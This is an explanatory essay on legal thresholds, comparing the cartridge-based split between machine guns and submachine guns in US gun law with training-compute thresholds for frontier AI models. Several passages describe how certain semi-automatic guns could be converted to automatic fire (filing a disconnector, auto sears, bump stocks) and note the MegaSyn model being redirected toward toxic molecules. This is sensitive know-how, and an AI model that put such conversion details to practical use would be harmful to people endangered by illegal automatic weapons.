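# Technical thresholds in weapons law and for frontier AI: cartridges, training compute and capability

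## What are the cartridge line and the compute line?

Firearms reference works divide automatic guns by the ammunition they fire. A machine gun fires rifle cartridges, and a submachine gun fires the smaller, weaker cartridges made for pistols. Governments have tried a similar line for the most advanced artificial intelligence models, attaching duties to models trained with more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations, such as 10^25 or 10^26. The cartridge line appears mostly in reference books, while the compute line is already in legislation. Both lines sort products by a part or number that an inspector can check, and both leave out much of what makes one product more dangerous than another.

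### Thresholds and proxies

A threshold is a rule that compares one quantity with a fixed value and attaches legal duties to whatever lies on one side of that value. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, finds such rules in nearly every field of policy. A US business with less than $500,000 in annual revenue is exempt from one part of federal labour law and its recordkeeping duties. A US bank with $250 billion or more in assets counts as "systemically important" and gets closer supervision from the Federal Reserve. Any part of a children's product that a child can reach may contain no more than 100 parts per million of lead.

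The lead limit restricts the poison itself, while the bank limit relies on a proxy. Regulators worry that the failure of one bank will bring down others. They cannot measure that risk in advance, so they use the bank's assets as a proxy, meaning something easy to measure that stands in for the danger the law is meant to prevent.

A proxy never fits perfectly. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, gives the example of a minimum driving age of sixteen. The rule is meant to let only responsible people drive, and it uses age as a proxy for responsibility. It is over-inclusive because it bars some responsible people, such as a careful fifteen-year-old, and under-inclusive because it allows some irresponsible people to drive, such as a reckless forty-year-old.

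On Schauer's account, any rule will produce misfits like these, however well it is drafted. If a police officer could exempt any fifteen-year-old who seemed mature, the age limit of sixteen would be a rule of thumb, and the officer's judgment would decide each case. A rule exists only to the extent that officials follow it even when the result is wrong. Schauer adds that a rule that fits its purpose perfectly when enacted may still misfit a case nobody had imagined, which is a serious problem for rules about any technology that changes quickly.

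It is also easier to correct a rule's mistake when it catches someone it shouldn't than when it misses someone it should catch. Schauer suggests that officials assert less power by excusing the first person than by stretching the rule to reach the second. An official may feel able to forgive the careful fifteen-year-old, but can hardly use a rule about age to take away the forty-year-old's licence. So a line that misses too much will tend to keep doing so until the legislature moves it.

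### Cartridges and their power

A cartridge is one complete round of ammunition, made up of a bullet, propellant, a primer, and a case that holds the other three together. When the user pulls the trigger, a firing pin strikes the primer, which ignites the propellant. The expanding gas drives the bullet down the barrel while the case seals the chamber behind it. People often call the whole round a "bullet", but the bullet is only the part that leaves the gun through the barrel.

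The usual measure of a cartridge's power is muzzle energy, the energy of the bullet as it leaves the barrel. It equals half the bullet's mass times the square of its speed, so a light, fast bullet can carry more energy than a heavy, slow one. Small Arms Survey's *Weapons Identification*, a handbook chapter for people who identify ammunition in conflict zones, lists approximate figures for the common military rounds. Each round's name gives the bullet's nominal diameter and the length of the case.

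| Cartridge | Class | Bullet weight | Muzzle velocity | Muzzle energy | Typical guns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 19 mm | pistol | 8.0 g | 440 m/s | 774 J | pistols, submachine guns |
| 5.56 × 45 mm | intermediate | 4.0 g | 875–950 m/s | 1,530–1,800 J | M16-type rifles, light machine guns |
| 7.62 × 39 mm | intermediate | 7.9 g | 715 m/s | 2,020 J | AK-series rifles |
| 7.62 × 51 mm | full-power rifle | 9.5 g | 838 m/s | 3,340 J | general-purpose machine guns, precision rifles |

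The 5.56 mm bullet weighs half as much as the 9 mm but carries about twice the energy. These figures vary with barrel length and the loading of the round. The speed given for the 9 mm is fairly high for a pistol's short barrel, so most pistols will deliver somewhat less than 774 J.

Intermediate cartridges are the newest of the three classes. In the first half of the twentieth century, most armies used a single full-power cartridge in both their rifles and their machine guns. The German military introduced an intermediate round during the Second World War, the Soviet Union adopted the 7.62 × 39 mm in 1943, and the United States adopted the 5.56 × 45 mm in the early 1960s. By then the term "submachine gun" was decades old. The older division into pistol and rifle cartridges survived because specialists count intermediate rounds as rifle cartridges.

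*The ARES Arms & Munitions Classification System* (Jenzen-Jones, Ferguson and colleagues, 2020), a scheme from a technical consultancy on weapons, separates intermediate from full-power cartridges by energy. An intermediate round gives between 1,300 and 2,600 J from a barrel at least 400 mm long, and a full-power round gives more. The scheme sets no energy figure for the boundary between pistol and rifle cartridges, which is the one that matters for submachine guns. It defines a pistol cartridge as one that people typically fire from handguns, generally less than 60 mm long overall, and a rifle cartridge as one that people typically fire from rifled long guns, generally 45 mm or longer. A round 50 mm long meets both length tests, so its classification depends on which type of gun people typically fire it from.

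In practice, the cartridge line seldom causes trouble, because there is a gap in energy between common military pistol and rifle rounds. The strongest pistol cartridge that Small Arms Survey lists produces 802 J, and the weakest rifle cartridge produces 1,417 J. The gap reflects which rounds armies chose to adopt, not a physical limit.

### Automatic fire and the convention

The other half of the definition concerns the trigger. A semi-automatic gun fires one shot for each pull, while an automatic gun keeps firing as long as the user holds the trigger down. Both use the energy of the fired cartridge to eject the empty case and load the next round. Most military rifles today have a switch for choosing between the two modes. People also use these terms loosely, and nearly every pistol called "automatic" is semi-automatic.

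Jenzen-Jones and colleagues define a submachine gun as a self-loading long gun that fires pistol cartridges and is capable of automatic fire. A long gun is one that the user holds with both hands and usually braces against the shoulder. They define a machine gun light enough for one person to carry as a self-loading long gun that fires rifle cartridges and whose main purpose is automatic fire from a bipod or a mount. Forgotten Weapons' *Machine Gun Terminology Part 2*, a specialist's short glossary, likewise defines a submachine gun as a fully automatic weapon with a pistol calibre and a shoulder stock.

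The cartridge only partly determines how specialists classify an automatic gun. The M16 can fire rifle cartridges automatically, but specialists call it an automatic rifle rather than a machine gun because its user fires it from the shoulder and mostly in single shots. Rifle ammunition therefore shows that an automatic gun is not a submachine gun, but not that it is a machine gun. The cartridge is a fairly good indicator of power and range. Submachine guns, which fire pistol cartridges, recoil little and are meant for close range, typically no more than 100 to 150 metres. The law may not follow these distinctions. US federal law, for example, calls every automatic weapon a "machine gun", including automatic pistols and shotguns.

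### Training compute

A large language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. To train it, a developer feeds it text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each next token, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this process uses, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

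A similar abbreviation, FLOP per second, measures how fast chips work rather than the total number of operations they perform. The law-journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likens the total to the distance a car has travelled, which would make FLOP per second the speedometer reading. A cluster of chips that sustains 10^19 FLOP per second for 44 days performs about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A cluster a tenth as fast reaches the same total in 440 days, so a threshold on training compute treats the two runs alike.

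For language models there is a simple estimate of the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. When the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards from the error to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many operations, or four, which brings the total to six.

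Take Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024 for anyone to download. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The model's training compute is nearly four times a line at 10^25 and a little over a third of a line at 10^26. By the same formula, a model of this size would have reached 10^25 with about 4.1 trillion tokens and 10^26 with about 41 trillion. Developers do this calculation before training starts because they have to budget for the chips.

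The estimate covers the main training run, usually called pre-training. It leaves out failed trial runs and the later rounds of training that turn a raw model into a usable product. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction belongs in the formula. There is no agreed standard yet for what to count, so a law that sets a compute threshold also has to define what counts toward it.

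### From compute to capability to risk

The case for counting the arithmetic used in training, which is harmless in itself, is that more compute tends to make a model more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage.

The early part of the chain is the best established. As developers increase compute, along with parameters and data, the model's error in predicting unseen text falls along a fairly smooth curve, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. But regulators want to know about capability, meaning the tasks a model can complete in the world, and capability rises less smoothly with compute. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, early models in the development of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication until compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when the score jumped well above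 chance.

Some researchers doubt that such jumps are real. They argue that all-or-nothing scoring makes steady improvement look sudden, since an answer with one wrong digit counts the same as nonsense. They may well be right about the models, but this is of limited help to a regulator, because many of the outcomes that matter are also all-or-nothing. A self-driving car, for example, either crashes or doesn't. Whether or not the jumps are real, compute predicts ability reasonably well across many models but poorly for a given ability at a given moment, so a particular hazard is unlikely to begin at exactly 10^25 or 10^26.

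The link between capability and risk is weaker still. A model that can find software flaws for defenders can find the same flaws for attackers, which is why lawmakers treat capability as a sign of danger. But the amount of harm also depends on who can use the model, what safeguards surround it and how widely people adopt it. Bommasani and colleagues count the lack of information about these factors among the main weaknesses of training compute as a proxy for risk.

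A compute line, like the driving age, misses some cases it should cover and covers some it shouldn't. Researchers set MegaSyn, a small model for drug discovery, to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical warfare agents. No threshold designed for large language models would cover MegaSyn. A compute line could also cover a video-generation model that took enormous compute to train but is no help to anyone planning an attack.

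The case for using compute instead of measuring capability directly rests largely on timing. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, but can test what a model does only once it exists, and can observe its effects on the world only after release. Compute is also easier for outsiders to check, because companies that rent out chips already bill by the hour. For these reasons, both the law-journal article and the California report accept compute, if at all, only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, not as the final measure of how dangerous a model is.

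A gun's cartridge has some of the same advantages. The designer chooses it before the gun is built, and an inspector can check it with a measuring tool. But cartridges come in steps. A designer who wanted a gun midway in power between the 9 mm and the weakest military rifle round would need a different cartridge and a manufacturer for it. An AI developer, by contrast, can plan a training run to end at any compute total, including one just short of 10^26.

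Can a legislature draw a line for AI, in compute or in measured capability, that tracks the danger closely enough to be worth having despite the cases it misclassifies? And how do AI developers respond once the line exists?

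## Does any law separate machine guns from submachine guns by cartridge?

A few US laws distinguish automatic guns by cartridge. In the 1930s several states adopted a model statute that put extra duties on owners of automatic guns firing pistol cartridges, and parts of it remain in force in Wisconsin and Arkansas. The stricter rules thus apply to guns firing the weaker cartridges. Elsewhere the distinction seems to be only a convention among specialists that places no legal duties on owners or makers.

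### What the specialists' definitions are for

Jenzen-Jones and colleagues wrote their classification scheme to give people in different professions, such as museum curators, lawyers, soldiers and customs officers, the same words for describing weapons to one another. Its stated purpose is to "convey the maximum amount of useful and practical information to the observer".

When guns are classified by cartridge, an investigator who reads "sub-machine gun" in a field report knows what ammunition to look for nearby and roughly how far the gun could do harm. Jenzen-Jones and colleagues say they sort guns by physical and mechanical features, not by looks or typical use. They don't quite keep to this, since their definition of a machine gun depends partly on its intended use.

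The handbooks' scheme does not aim to replace existing definitions wholesale, and armies can go on naming weapons by role. If a specialist moves a gun from one class to the other, its owner needs no new licence and its maker faces no new duty. The scheme is therefore a classification, and the line it draws would become a threshold only if a legislature attached duties to one side of it.

International agreements name the two classes without attaching different duties to them. The International Tracing Instrument, a 2005 UN agreement on tracing illicit guns, contains what Jenzen-Jones and colleagues consider the most authoritative international definition of small arms and light weapons. It lists submachine guns, assault rifles and light machine guns as separate examples of "small arms", broadly weapons for one person. It lists heavy machine guns among "light weapons", broadly weapons for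 a crew of two or three. The instrument defines none of these types, and its list largely repeats one that a panel of UN experts drew up in 1997. A government has the same duty to trace a gun whether it classifies the gun as a submachine gun or a light machine gun.

Germany's War Weapons List, which sets out the arms that need a licence under the country's weapons-control law, also has separate entries for machine guns and submachine guns. Both need the licence, except for some obsolete designs.

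### The Uniform Machine Gun Act

The exception began with a model statute, the Uniform Machine Gun Act of 1932. The National Crime Commission and the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws started work on it in the late 1920s, aiming for a machine gun law that every state could adopt in the same words. They took about six years to agree, according to Charles (2023), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Patrick J. Charles in Support of Petitioners*, a history that Charles submitted to the US Supreme Court.

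Its definition of a machine gun does not depend on the cartridge. It covers a weapon "of any description" that can discharge more than five shots from a magazine by a single function of the firing device. The threshold varied between states. Wisconsin lowered it to more than two shots, while Virginia raised it to more than seven and added any weapon that could fire more than sixteen shots without reloading. In the same year, the U.S. Congress' *An Act To control the possession, sale, transfer, and use of pistols* (1932) set the threshold for the District of Columbia at more than twelve shots without reloading, and included semi-automatic fire.

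Under the *Uniform Machine Gun Act*, a gun could be a machine gun whatever cartridge it fired. The cartridge determined only which machine guns carried the heavier duties. The act is easiest to follow in the version the Wisconsin Legislature adopted in 1933, chapter 164 of the Wisconsin statutes.

The chapter created two crimes. Anyone who possessed or used a machine gun while committing a violent crime faced at least twenty years in prison, and anyone who possessed or used one for an "offensive or aggressive purpose" faced at least ten. Purpose is hard to prove, particularly when the police find a gun before anyone has fired it. The act therefore required courts to presume an aggressive purpose in certain circumstances, which in practice left the defendant to disprove it.

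Only some of these circumstances depended on the cartridge. Whatever the ammunition, courts were to presume an aggressive purpose if the gun was on premises that its possessor neither owned nor rented, or if the possessor had been convicted of a violent crime or was a foreign-born person who had not become a citizen.

Suppose two neighbours, both citizens with clean records, each own a working machine gun and keep it at home with some ammunition. One gun fires .45 pistol cartridges and the other fires rifle cartridges.

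The first owner has a gun "adapted to use pistol cartridges" of .30 calibre or larger, and must register it with the secretary of state every year. The registration lists the model and serial number, the owner's name, address and occupation, where the gun came from and what it is for. If the owner fails to register, courts presume an aggressive purpose. They also presume it for a registered gun if pistol shells that fit it, loaded or empty, are nearby. Courts would presumably do the same if the owner kept those cartridges for an ordinary .45 pistol.

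The owner of a machine gun that uses rifle cartridges does not have to register it, and rifle cartridges found near the gun do not create a presumption that its purpose is aggressive or offensive. The act does not prohibit possession of a machine gun "other than one adapted to use pistol cartridges" of that size if the purpose is "manifestly not aggressive or offensive". The section on search warrants covers only guns for pistol cartridges.

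Charles describes the model act as an attempt to outlaw all machine guns outside the military, the police and science, but the enacted texts are looser. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to define the term "machine gun"* (1934) has the same exception for guns that do not take pistol cartridges, as well as exceptions for scientific purposes and unusable keepsakes.

By 1965 the same chapter of Wisconsin's statutes also contained a general ban on selling, possessing, using or transporting any "machine gun or other full automatic firearm", punishable by one to three years in prison. The 1971 statutes still contained both provisions. On its face, the exception for rifle-cartridge guns applied to the whole chapter, so it limited the general ban too.

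### Why the weaker cartridge drew the stricter rule

The statutes contain no reason for treating the two kinds of gun differently, but the history of the guns suggests one. Until the 1920s, automatic fire came from heavy weapons that were rarely on sale to the public. Charles quotes a 1921 police magazine that put their weight at sixteen to twenty pounds and complained that they were complicated and required long training. A robbery would be over before anyone could get one ready to fire. As late as 1925, only West Virginia and Vermont restricted machine guns, and neither defined the term.

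The Thompson submachine gun, or "Tommy Gun", changed this. It weighed under ten pounds, had 38 parts and could take a drum of 100 pistol cartridges. Its maker, the Auto-Ordnance Corporation, sold it as "the gun that makes one man equal twenty" and at first marketed it as an "anti-bandit gun". Charles writes that for many years criminals wanted the Thompson more than any other gun capable of automatic fire. By the autumn of 1926 newspapers were reporting that machine-gun thieves had killed a postal employee, and a bank hold-up followed in 1927.

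The Thompson was a weak weapon by muzzle energy. Jenzen-Jones and colleagues give its .45 cartridge about 584 J, roughly a sixth of the energy of a full-power rifle round. But a bank robber fires across a room, where a pistol bullet is deadly enough, and needs a gun that fits in a car or under a coat and that one person can control while it fires. Pistol ammunition makes such a gun easier to build because its low recoil and pressure allow a lighter, simpler mechanism.

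The drafters appear to have used the cartridge to judge how portable a gun was, and portability to judge how likely it was to be misused. The handbooks use the cartridge to judge power and range. Both uses are reasonable, but they can justify opposite rules. A legislature worried about armies would put the stricter rule on the rifle cartridge, while one worried about gangsters would put it on the pistol cartridge. The Senate Finance Committee's *Taxation and Regulation of Firearms*, a report on the federal bill of 1934, gave gangsters as the motive, saying that the gangster "must be deprived of his most dangerous weapon". The resulting law nevertheless defined a machine gun by how it fired, regardless of its cartridge.

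The cartridge was already an imperfect proxy for portability in 1932. Charles lists the guns that, by his account, everyone agreed private persons should not have. They include the Thompson, a Luger pistol with a 32-round drum, the Browning M1918 automatic rifle and the Colt Monitor, a police version of the Browning. One person could carry and fire the Browning or the Monitor, but both used full-power rifle cartridges, so the Wisconsin text did not require their owners to register. In Schauer's terms, the line was under-inclusive from the start, and perhaps the drafters accepted this because the Thompson was the gun in the headlines.

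In 1933 the National Rifle Association and other shooting organisations opposed machine gun bills in North Dakota, Oregon and Texas because the wording threatened semi-automatic sporting guns. They did not object to keeping machine guns from private owners, and they described the bills in Wisconsin, Kansas and Minnesota in terms such as "sane" and "satisfactory".

### What survives of the line

Maryland left out the calibre limit from the beginning. The act in the Maryland General Assembly's *Session Laws, 1933 Session* (1933) has the same title and much of the same wording, but it required the registration of every machine gun, and shells of any kind near the gun raised the presumption. Its section on search warrants had no calibre limit either. The Maryland Code's *Criminal Law § 4-405* still refers to "shells" without a calibre limit, and the Maryland State Police's *Machine Gun Registration*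 page says all owners must register within 24 hours and renew each May.

Connecticut and Virginia at first applied a stricter rule to machine guns that fired pistol cartridges of .30 calibre or larger, and later extended it to every machine gun. In 1984 the Connecticut General Assembly replaced the references to those cartridges with "projectiles of any caliber" and defined a projectile as a bullet of any size. The *Uniform Machine Gun Act* in the Code of Virginia keeps its old title and most of its old structure. It still allows possession for a manifestly peaceful purpose, but the owner must now register the gun whatever cartridge it fires.

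Montana loosened its law instead. The Montana Code Annotated's *Registration of machine guns* (1997) still required owners to register machine guns chambered for pistol cartridges every February. The code's *Presumption of offensive or aggressive purpose* (2011) tied the presumption only to a conviction for a violent crime, so neither a missing registration nor a nearby shell would raise it. The code's *Exceptions* (2013) covered any machine gun held for a manifestly non-aggressive purpose, with no mention of cartridges.

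Parts of this distinction survive in two states. In Arkansas, pistol shells of .30 calibre or larger near a machine gun still raise the presumption of aggressive purpose, according to *Machine Guns & Automatic Firearms in Arkansas*, a summary by the gun-control organisation Giffords. The distinction has a larger effect in Wisconsin. As of August 2026, Wisconsin law makes it a felony to sell, possess, use or transport a machine gun, but exempts "a machine gun other than one adapted to use pistol cartridges" if the owner's purpose is manifestly not aggressive or offensive.

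Read literally, the exemption allows a peaceful collector in Wisconsin to keep a working belt-fed gun that fires rifle cartridges, but the same collector would need another ground for keeping a Thompson, such as authorisation from a police chief or sheriff, or a scientific purpose. The exemption has little practical reach because federal law requires registration of all machine guns and generally prohibits private possession of any made after 19 May 1986. It is still the clearest case of a current law under which the cartridge alone can determine whether a machine gun is lawful.

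The changes in Connecticut and Virginia would make sense if a gun's cartridge no longer indicated how dangerous it was, but the codes give only the new wording, not the reasons for it. The states may also have had a simpler reason. Once a state registers some machine guns, registering the rest takes little extra work, and the police no longer have to work out what a gun fires to know whether its owner has broken the law.

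### Guns that straddle the line

Since the 1930s, designers have produced several guns that fit neither category well. The German army introduced one during the Second World War as the MP 43, for *Maschinenpistole*, the German word for a submachine gun. It fired a shortened 7.92 × 33 mm rifle cartridge with a muzzle energy of roughly 1,900 J, more than twice that of the 9 mm pistol round. The army later renamed it the StG 44, for *Sturmgewehr*, the source of the English term "assault rifle". Jenzen-Jones and colleagues would class it as an automatic rifle. They advise against the term "assault rifle" in most contexts because it describes a role and has no agreed boundaries.

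The US Army did something similar in the Vietnam War when it shortened the barrel of the M16 rifle to less than 300 mm and called the result the XM177 submachine gun. The name fairly described how soldiers used it, at close range and in cramped places, but it fired the same 5.56 mm cartridge as the M16, so by cartridge it was still a rifle. The short barrel gave its bullets less energy than those from a full-length M16, but that difference doesn't affect a classification based on cartridge.

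The FN P90, a compact Belgian gun, poses the opposite problem. Its 5.7 × 28 mm cartridge fires a 2-gram bullet at about 715 m/s, the same speed as the much heavier bullet of an AK-series rifle. Jenzen-Jones and colleagues nevertheless list it as a handgun cartridge, which makes the P90 a submachine gun. They put it in a high-velocity group for rounds under 6 mm in calibre that reach at least 600 m/s from a barrel of 100 mm or more. The cartridge's muzzle energy of 511 J is about a third lower than that of the 9 mm cartridge, which seems to support the classification.

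Energy is a poor guide, however. FN designed the round to go through body armour that stops ordinary pistol bullets, so the weaker cartridge may be more dangerous against a soldier in a vest. The classification also depends partly on which other guns are on the market, because the scheme classifies a round by the guns people typically use it in. FN designed this one for the P90 and only later sold a pistol that used it.

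A curator can explain a borderline gun on its label, but a statute has to classify it. The Uniform Machine Gun Act would apply its more lenient rule to the MP 43, the XM177 and the P90. The first two fire rifle cartridges. The P90 fires a pistol cartridge, but its caliber of 5.7 mm, or about .22 inch, is below the act's minimum of .30. That minimum probably did no harm in 1932, when it excluded little beyond .22s and the smallest pocket-pistol rounds. But the XM177 and the P90 are both lighter and easier to hide than the Thompson, the gun that the strict rule was evidently meant for.

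Armies wanted short guns with more effective ammunition, so no manufacturer had to design around the act for this to happen. Short automatic rifles have since largely replaced submachine guns in military use. Wisconsin's exemption no longer has the .30 minimum, so the stricter rule now covers the P90 but still not the XM177.

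## How well has a definition by function held up?

Federal law puts the Thompson, the XM177 and the P90 in one category because in 1934 Congress gave machine guns a functional definition, based on how they fire. A gun is a machine gun if it fires more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger", whatever its cartridge. New ammunition has never caused a problem for this wording, but devices that let a gun fire almost as fast as a machine gun have, because on one reading the trigger still functions separately for every shot.

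### From twelve shots to one function of the trigger

The Justice Department's first draft used a number to define a machine gun. The U.S. Congress' *H.R. 9066* (1934), which contains the bill and the House hearings, defines it as a weapon that can fire "automatically or semiautomatically twelve or more shots without reloading". Karl Frederick, a lawyer and president of the National Rifle Association, first saw the printed bill on the morning he testified, and he criticised the definition before anything else.

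Frederick first pointed out that a Thompson or a Browning automatic rifle would escape the bill with a magazine that held 11 rounds, because the number of shots either gun can fire without reloading depends only on the magazine. Representative Woodruff agreed and suggested that changing a magazine to meet such a limit would be very simple. Neither man could point to a manufacturer who had done it. When another member asked how many of these guns were on sale with magazines of fewer than 12 rounds, Frederick said he did not know.

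The draft also covered guns it was not meant for. Attorney General Homer Cummings told the committee that the bill did not affect owners of ordinary shotguns or rifles. But its definition included semi-automatic fire, so a self-loading sporting rifle with a large enough magazine would have counted as a machine gun. Charles treats this as the association's main reason for objecting. At the hearing, Representative Samuel Hill asked why the definition had to mention the trigger. Frederick answered that the trigger was "the essence of a machine gun", and that without that wording the law would cover the ordinary repeating rifle and shotgun.

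The department's twelve-shot line was nearly the same as one Congress had already used in its 1932 law for the District of Columbia. By Frederick's account, that law was substantially a uniform act that he had first drafted about 14 years earlier. The two lines differed only for a gun that fired exactly twelve shots, which was a machine gun under the bill but not under the District's law.

Frederick's replacement covered any "machine gun or submachine gun" that fired more than one shot automatically, without manual reloading, by a single function of the trigger. "More than one" is still a number, but a manufacturer cannot avoid the definition by fitting a smaller magazine. To fall outside it, a gun must fire only one shot for each function of the trigger, and such a gun is not automatic.

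Charles traces the phrase to a Pennsylvania law of 1929, which applied to guns that could fire at least twice in a row "at a single function of the trigger or firing device". The Uniform Machine Gun Act took "single function" from that law. Minnesota's 1933 law instead covered every gun that reloaded itself, whether it fired singly "by separate trigger pressure" or "continuously by continuous trigger pressure", but excluded semi-automatic sporting rifles unless someone had altered them to fire continuously. Minnesota's wording describes what the shooter's finger does, while Pennsylvania's could refer to either the finger or the trigger.

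Nobody at the hearing remarked on that difference, though Hill came close. He asked whether a manufacturer could build a gun that needed more than one function of the trigger and still served, "in a large way", the purpose of a machine gun. Frederick did not think so, which was a reasonable answer about the guns of 1934. He said a person could fire the Army's pistol as fast as they could pull the trigger, but it would be much less effective than a gun that kept firing with a single pull.

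The committee replaced H.R. 9066 with a new bill, H.R. 9741, which contained Frederick's phrase. President Roosevelt signed it on 26 June 1934 as the National Firearms Act. The new text still said "automatically or semi-automatically", but "or semi-automatically" can have added little, since an ordinary semi-automatic gun fires only once by a single function of the trigger. The definition no longer includes those words.

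### The present definition

The definition is now in section 5845(b) of the *Internal Revenue Code*, the federal tax statute, because the 1934 act works by taxing and registering guns. It covers any weapon that "shoots, is designed to shoot, or can be readily restored to ..." more than one shot automatically, "without manual reloading, by a single function of the trigger". It also covers the frame or receiver of such a weapon, which is the body that holds the working parts, and any set of parts that the person who has them could assemble into a machine gun.

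The definition also covers conversion parts, so a small piece of metal can count as a machine gun under the law. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) reached that conclusion in Ruling 81-4 about the "auto sear", a drop-in device that made certain semi-automatic AR-15 rifles fire automatically. In 1986 Congress extended the definition, which had covered combinations of parts, to any single part designed and intended only for conversion.

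Submachine guns are machine guns under this definition. An archived federal guide, *National Firearms Act Definitions*, gives the Thompson, the MAC-10 and the Uzi as its examples of "machineguns", and specialists call all three submachine guns. Most of the guns that owners and makers first registered under the act were also submachine guns. Charles reports that 8,458 of the 11,413 machine guns and machine rifles registered by the end of October 1935, about three-quarters, were Thompsons.

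A gun's rate of fire does not determine whether it is a machine gun either. The nineteenth-century Gatling gun fires rapidly from several rotating barrels as its operator turns a crank. Federal officials have long held that it is not a machine gun, because the operator's hand controls the rate of fire and so the gun does not fire automatically. The Minigun, a modern military weapon, also has rotating barrels, but an electric motor turns them. In 2004 ATF ruled that it is a machine gun, because one operation of its trigger starts the motor and the gun then fires up to 6,000 rounds a minute.

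The registration system that the definition was written for is now less secure legally. CBS News' *DOJ says it won't enforce provisions of 1934 firearms law* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Justice Department said it would stop enforcing parts of the 1934 act, after a federal judge declared much of it unconstitutional. *Justice Department eases federal registration requirements for silencers, short-barreled rifles* (Williams, 2026) lists the affected items as silencers, short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, and certain other guns. The general ban on machine guns made after May 1986 is in a different statute that uses the 1934 definition, so the definition would still matter even if the registration rules ended.

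### "Designed to shoot" and "readily restored"

In the early 1980s several companies sold semi-automatic guns that needed very little work to become automatic. One was the KG-9, a 9 mm pistol that fired from an open bolt. In such a gun the bolt, a heavy sliding block, stays at the rear until the shooter pulls the trigger. It then runs forward and pushes a cartridge into the barrel, and a firing pin fixed to its face sets the cartridge off. The blast throws the bolt back. If nothing catches it there, it keeps running forward and firing rounds for as long as the shooter holds the trigger.

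In the KG-9, a part called the disconnector caught the bolt after each shot. ATF found that cutting, filing or grinding this part would make the pistol fire automatically. As sold, however, the KG-9 fired one shot for each pull of the trigger, so the agency could not say that it "shoots" automatically. The agency could not use "readily restored" either, because it took that phrase to cover guns that had once fired automatically and no longer did, and the KG-9 had never fired automatically.

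In Ruling 82-2 the agency read the remaining words, "designed to shoot", to include a gun that had never fired automatically but had features that made automatic fire possible after a simple modification. It therefore classified the KG-9 as a machine gun. Ruling 82-8 applied the same reasoning to the SM10 and SM11A1 pistols and the SAC carbine, which had the same kind of bolt and firing pin.

This is a broad reading of "designed". In ordinary speech, a gun that fires one shot per pull is designed to do that, even if its owner can easily alter it. But a narrower reading would have let a company sell what was nearly a submachine gun, which the customer could finish with a few minutes of filing. The agency softened the effect by applying each ruling only to guns made from a certain date. The KG-9 ruling, for example, covered guns made from 19 January 1982 but not identical ones made earlier.

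"Readily restored" has a similar difficulty. The statute does not say how much time, skill or equipment a restoration can take and still count as ready, so the answer depends on the particular gun. In *United States v. TRW Rifle 7.62X51MM Caliber* (2006), a federal appeals court had to decide whether a single M14-type rifle that ATF had seized from its owner was a machinegun.

### A gun with no trigger

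In 1983 William York's company, York Arms of Utah, took a more literal approach and advertised the "Sputter Gun", a 9 mm weapon built around seven major parts of the Sten, a British submachine gun of the Second World War. The gun had no trigger. The user released the bolt from a safety slot, and the gun fired at about 500 rounds a minute until the magazine was empty, which took about four seconds with 32 rounds. The argument was that a gun without a trigger cannot fire by a function of the trigger, so its buyer would owe no tax and fill in no forms.

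Nobody with authority ever decided whether that was right. An ATF employee who visited the company suggested that the shooter's finger might count as the trigger, but the agency issued no ruling on the gun, which never went into production. ATF did rule that year, in Ruling 83-5, on the YAC STEN MK II, a semi-automatic copy of the Sten, apparently from the same company. It decided that case on the words "designed to shoot", as it had with the KG-9.

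York's argument was probably weaker than it looked. The Minigun ruling of 2004 describes a trigger as the part used to start the firing sequence, and whatever released the Sputter Gun's bolt did that. Still, York could make the argument only because Congress had shortened the older state wording. Pennsylvania's "trigger or firing device" would have made it hard to sustain.

### Bump stocks

The most important dispute was over the word "function". It reached the Supreme Court because of the bump stock, a plastic accessory for firing a semi-automatic rifle very quickly.

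Pulling the trigger of an AR-15 releases a spring-loaded hammer, which strikes the firing pin. The rifle then ejects the empty case, loads the next cartridge and swings the hammer back onto the disconnector, which holds it until the shooter lets the trigger forward. Another pull can then release the hammer again. Automatic versions have an extra part, the auto sear, which releases the hammer after each reloading for as long as the shooter keeps the trigger back.

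A bump stock leaves all this unchanged. It replaces the part of the rifle that rests against the shoulder and lets the rest of the gun slide back and forth. The shooter keeps the trigger finger still on a ledge and pushes the rifle forward with the other hand. Recoil drives the rifle back, away from the finger, and the trigger resets. The forward push then brings the trigger against the finger again and fires the next shot. Skilled shooters can do the same without a bump stock, such as by hooking the trigger finger through a belt loop, but with much less control.

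For years ATF held, on more than ten occasions, that bump stocks were lawful. In October 2017 a gunman used rifles fitted with them to fire into a concert crowd in Las Vegas, killing 58 people and wounding more than 500. Members of Congress introduced bills to ban the devices, but none passed. In 2018 ATF reversed itself with a rule that defined a "single function of the trigger" as a single pull "and analogous motions", and gave owners 90 days to destroy their bump stocks or hand them in. Michael Cargill handed in two under protest and sued.

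In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled against the agency by six votes to three. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, took "function of the trigger" to mean the way the trigger sets off the firing mechanism, which on an ordinary rifle is the trigger's physical movement. With a bump stock, the trigger still has to reset and move again before each new shot, so each shot comes from a separate function, however quickly the shots follow one another. On this reading, it doesn't matter whether the trigger moves because a finger pulls back or because the rifle slides forward.

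Thomas added that a rifle with a bump stock would not fire "automatically" even if the whole burst counted as one function, because the shooter must also keep just the right pressure on the front of the rifle with the other hand. Similarly, ATF had already agreed that the Ithaca Model 37, a shotgun that fires repeatedly if its user holds the trigger down and works the pump by hand, was not firing automatically, since the user had to pump it.

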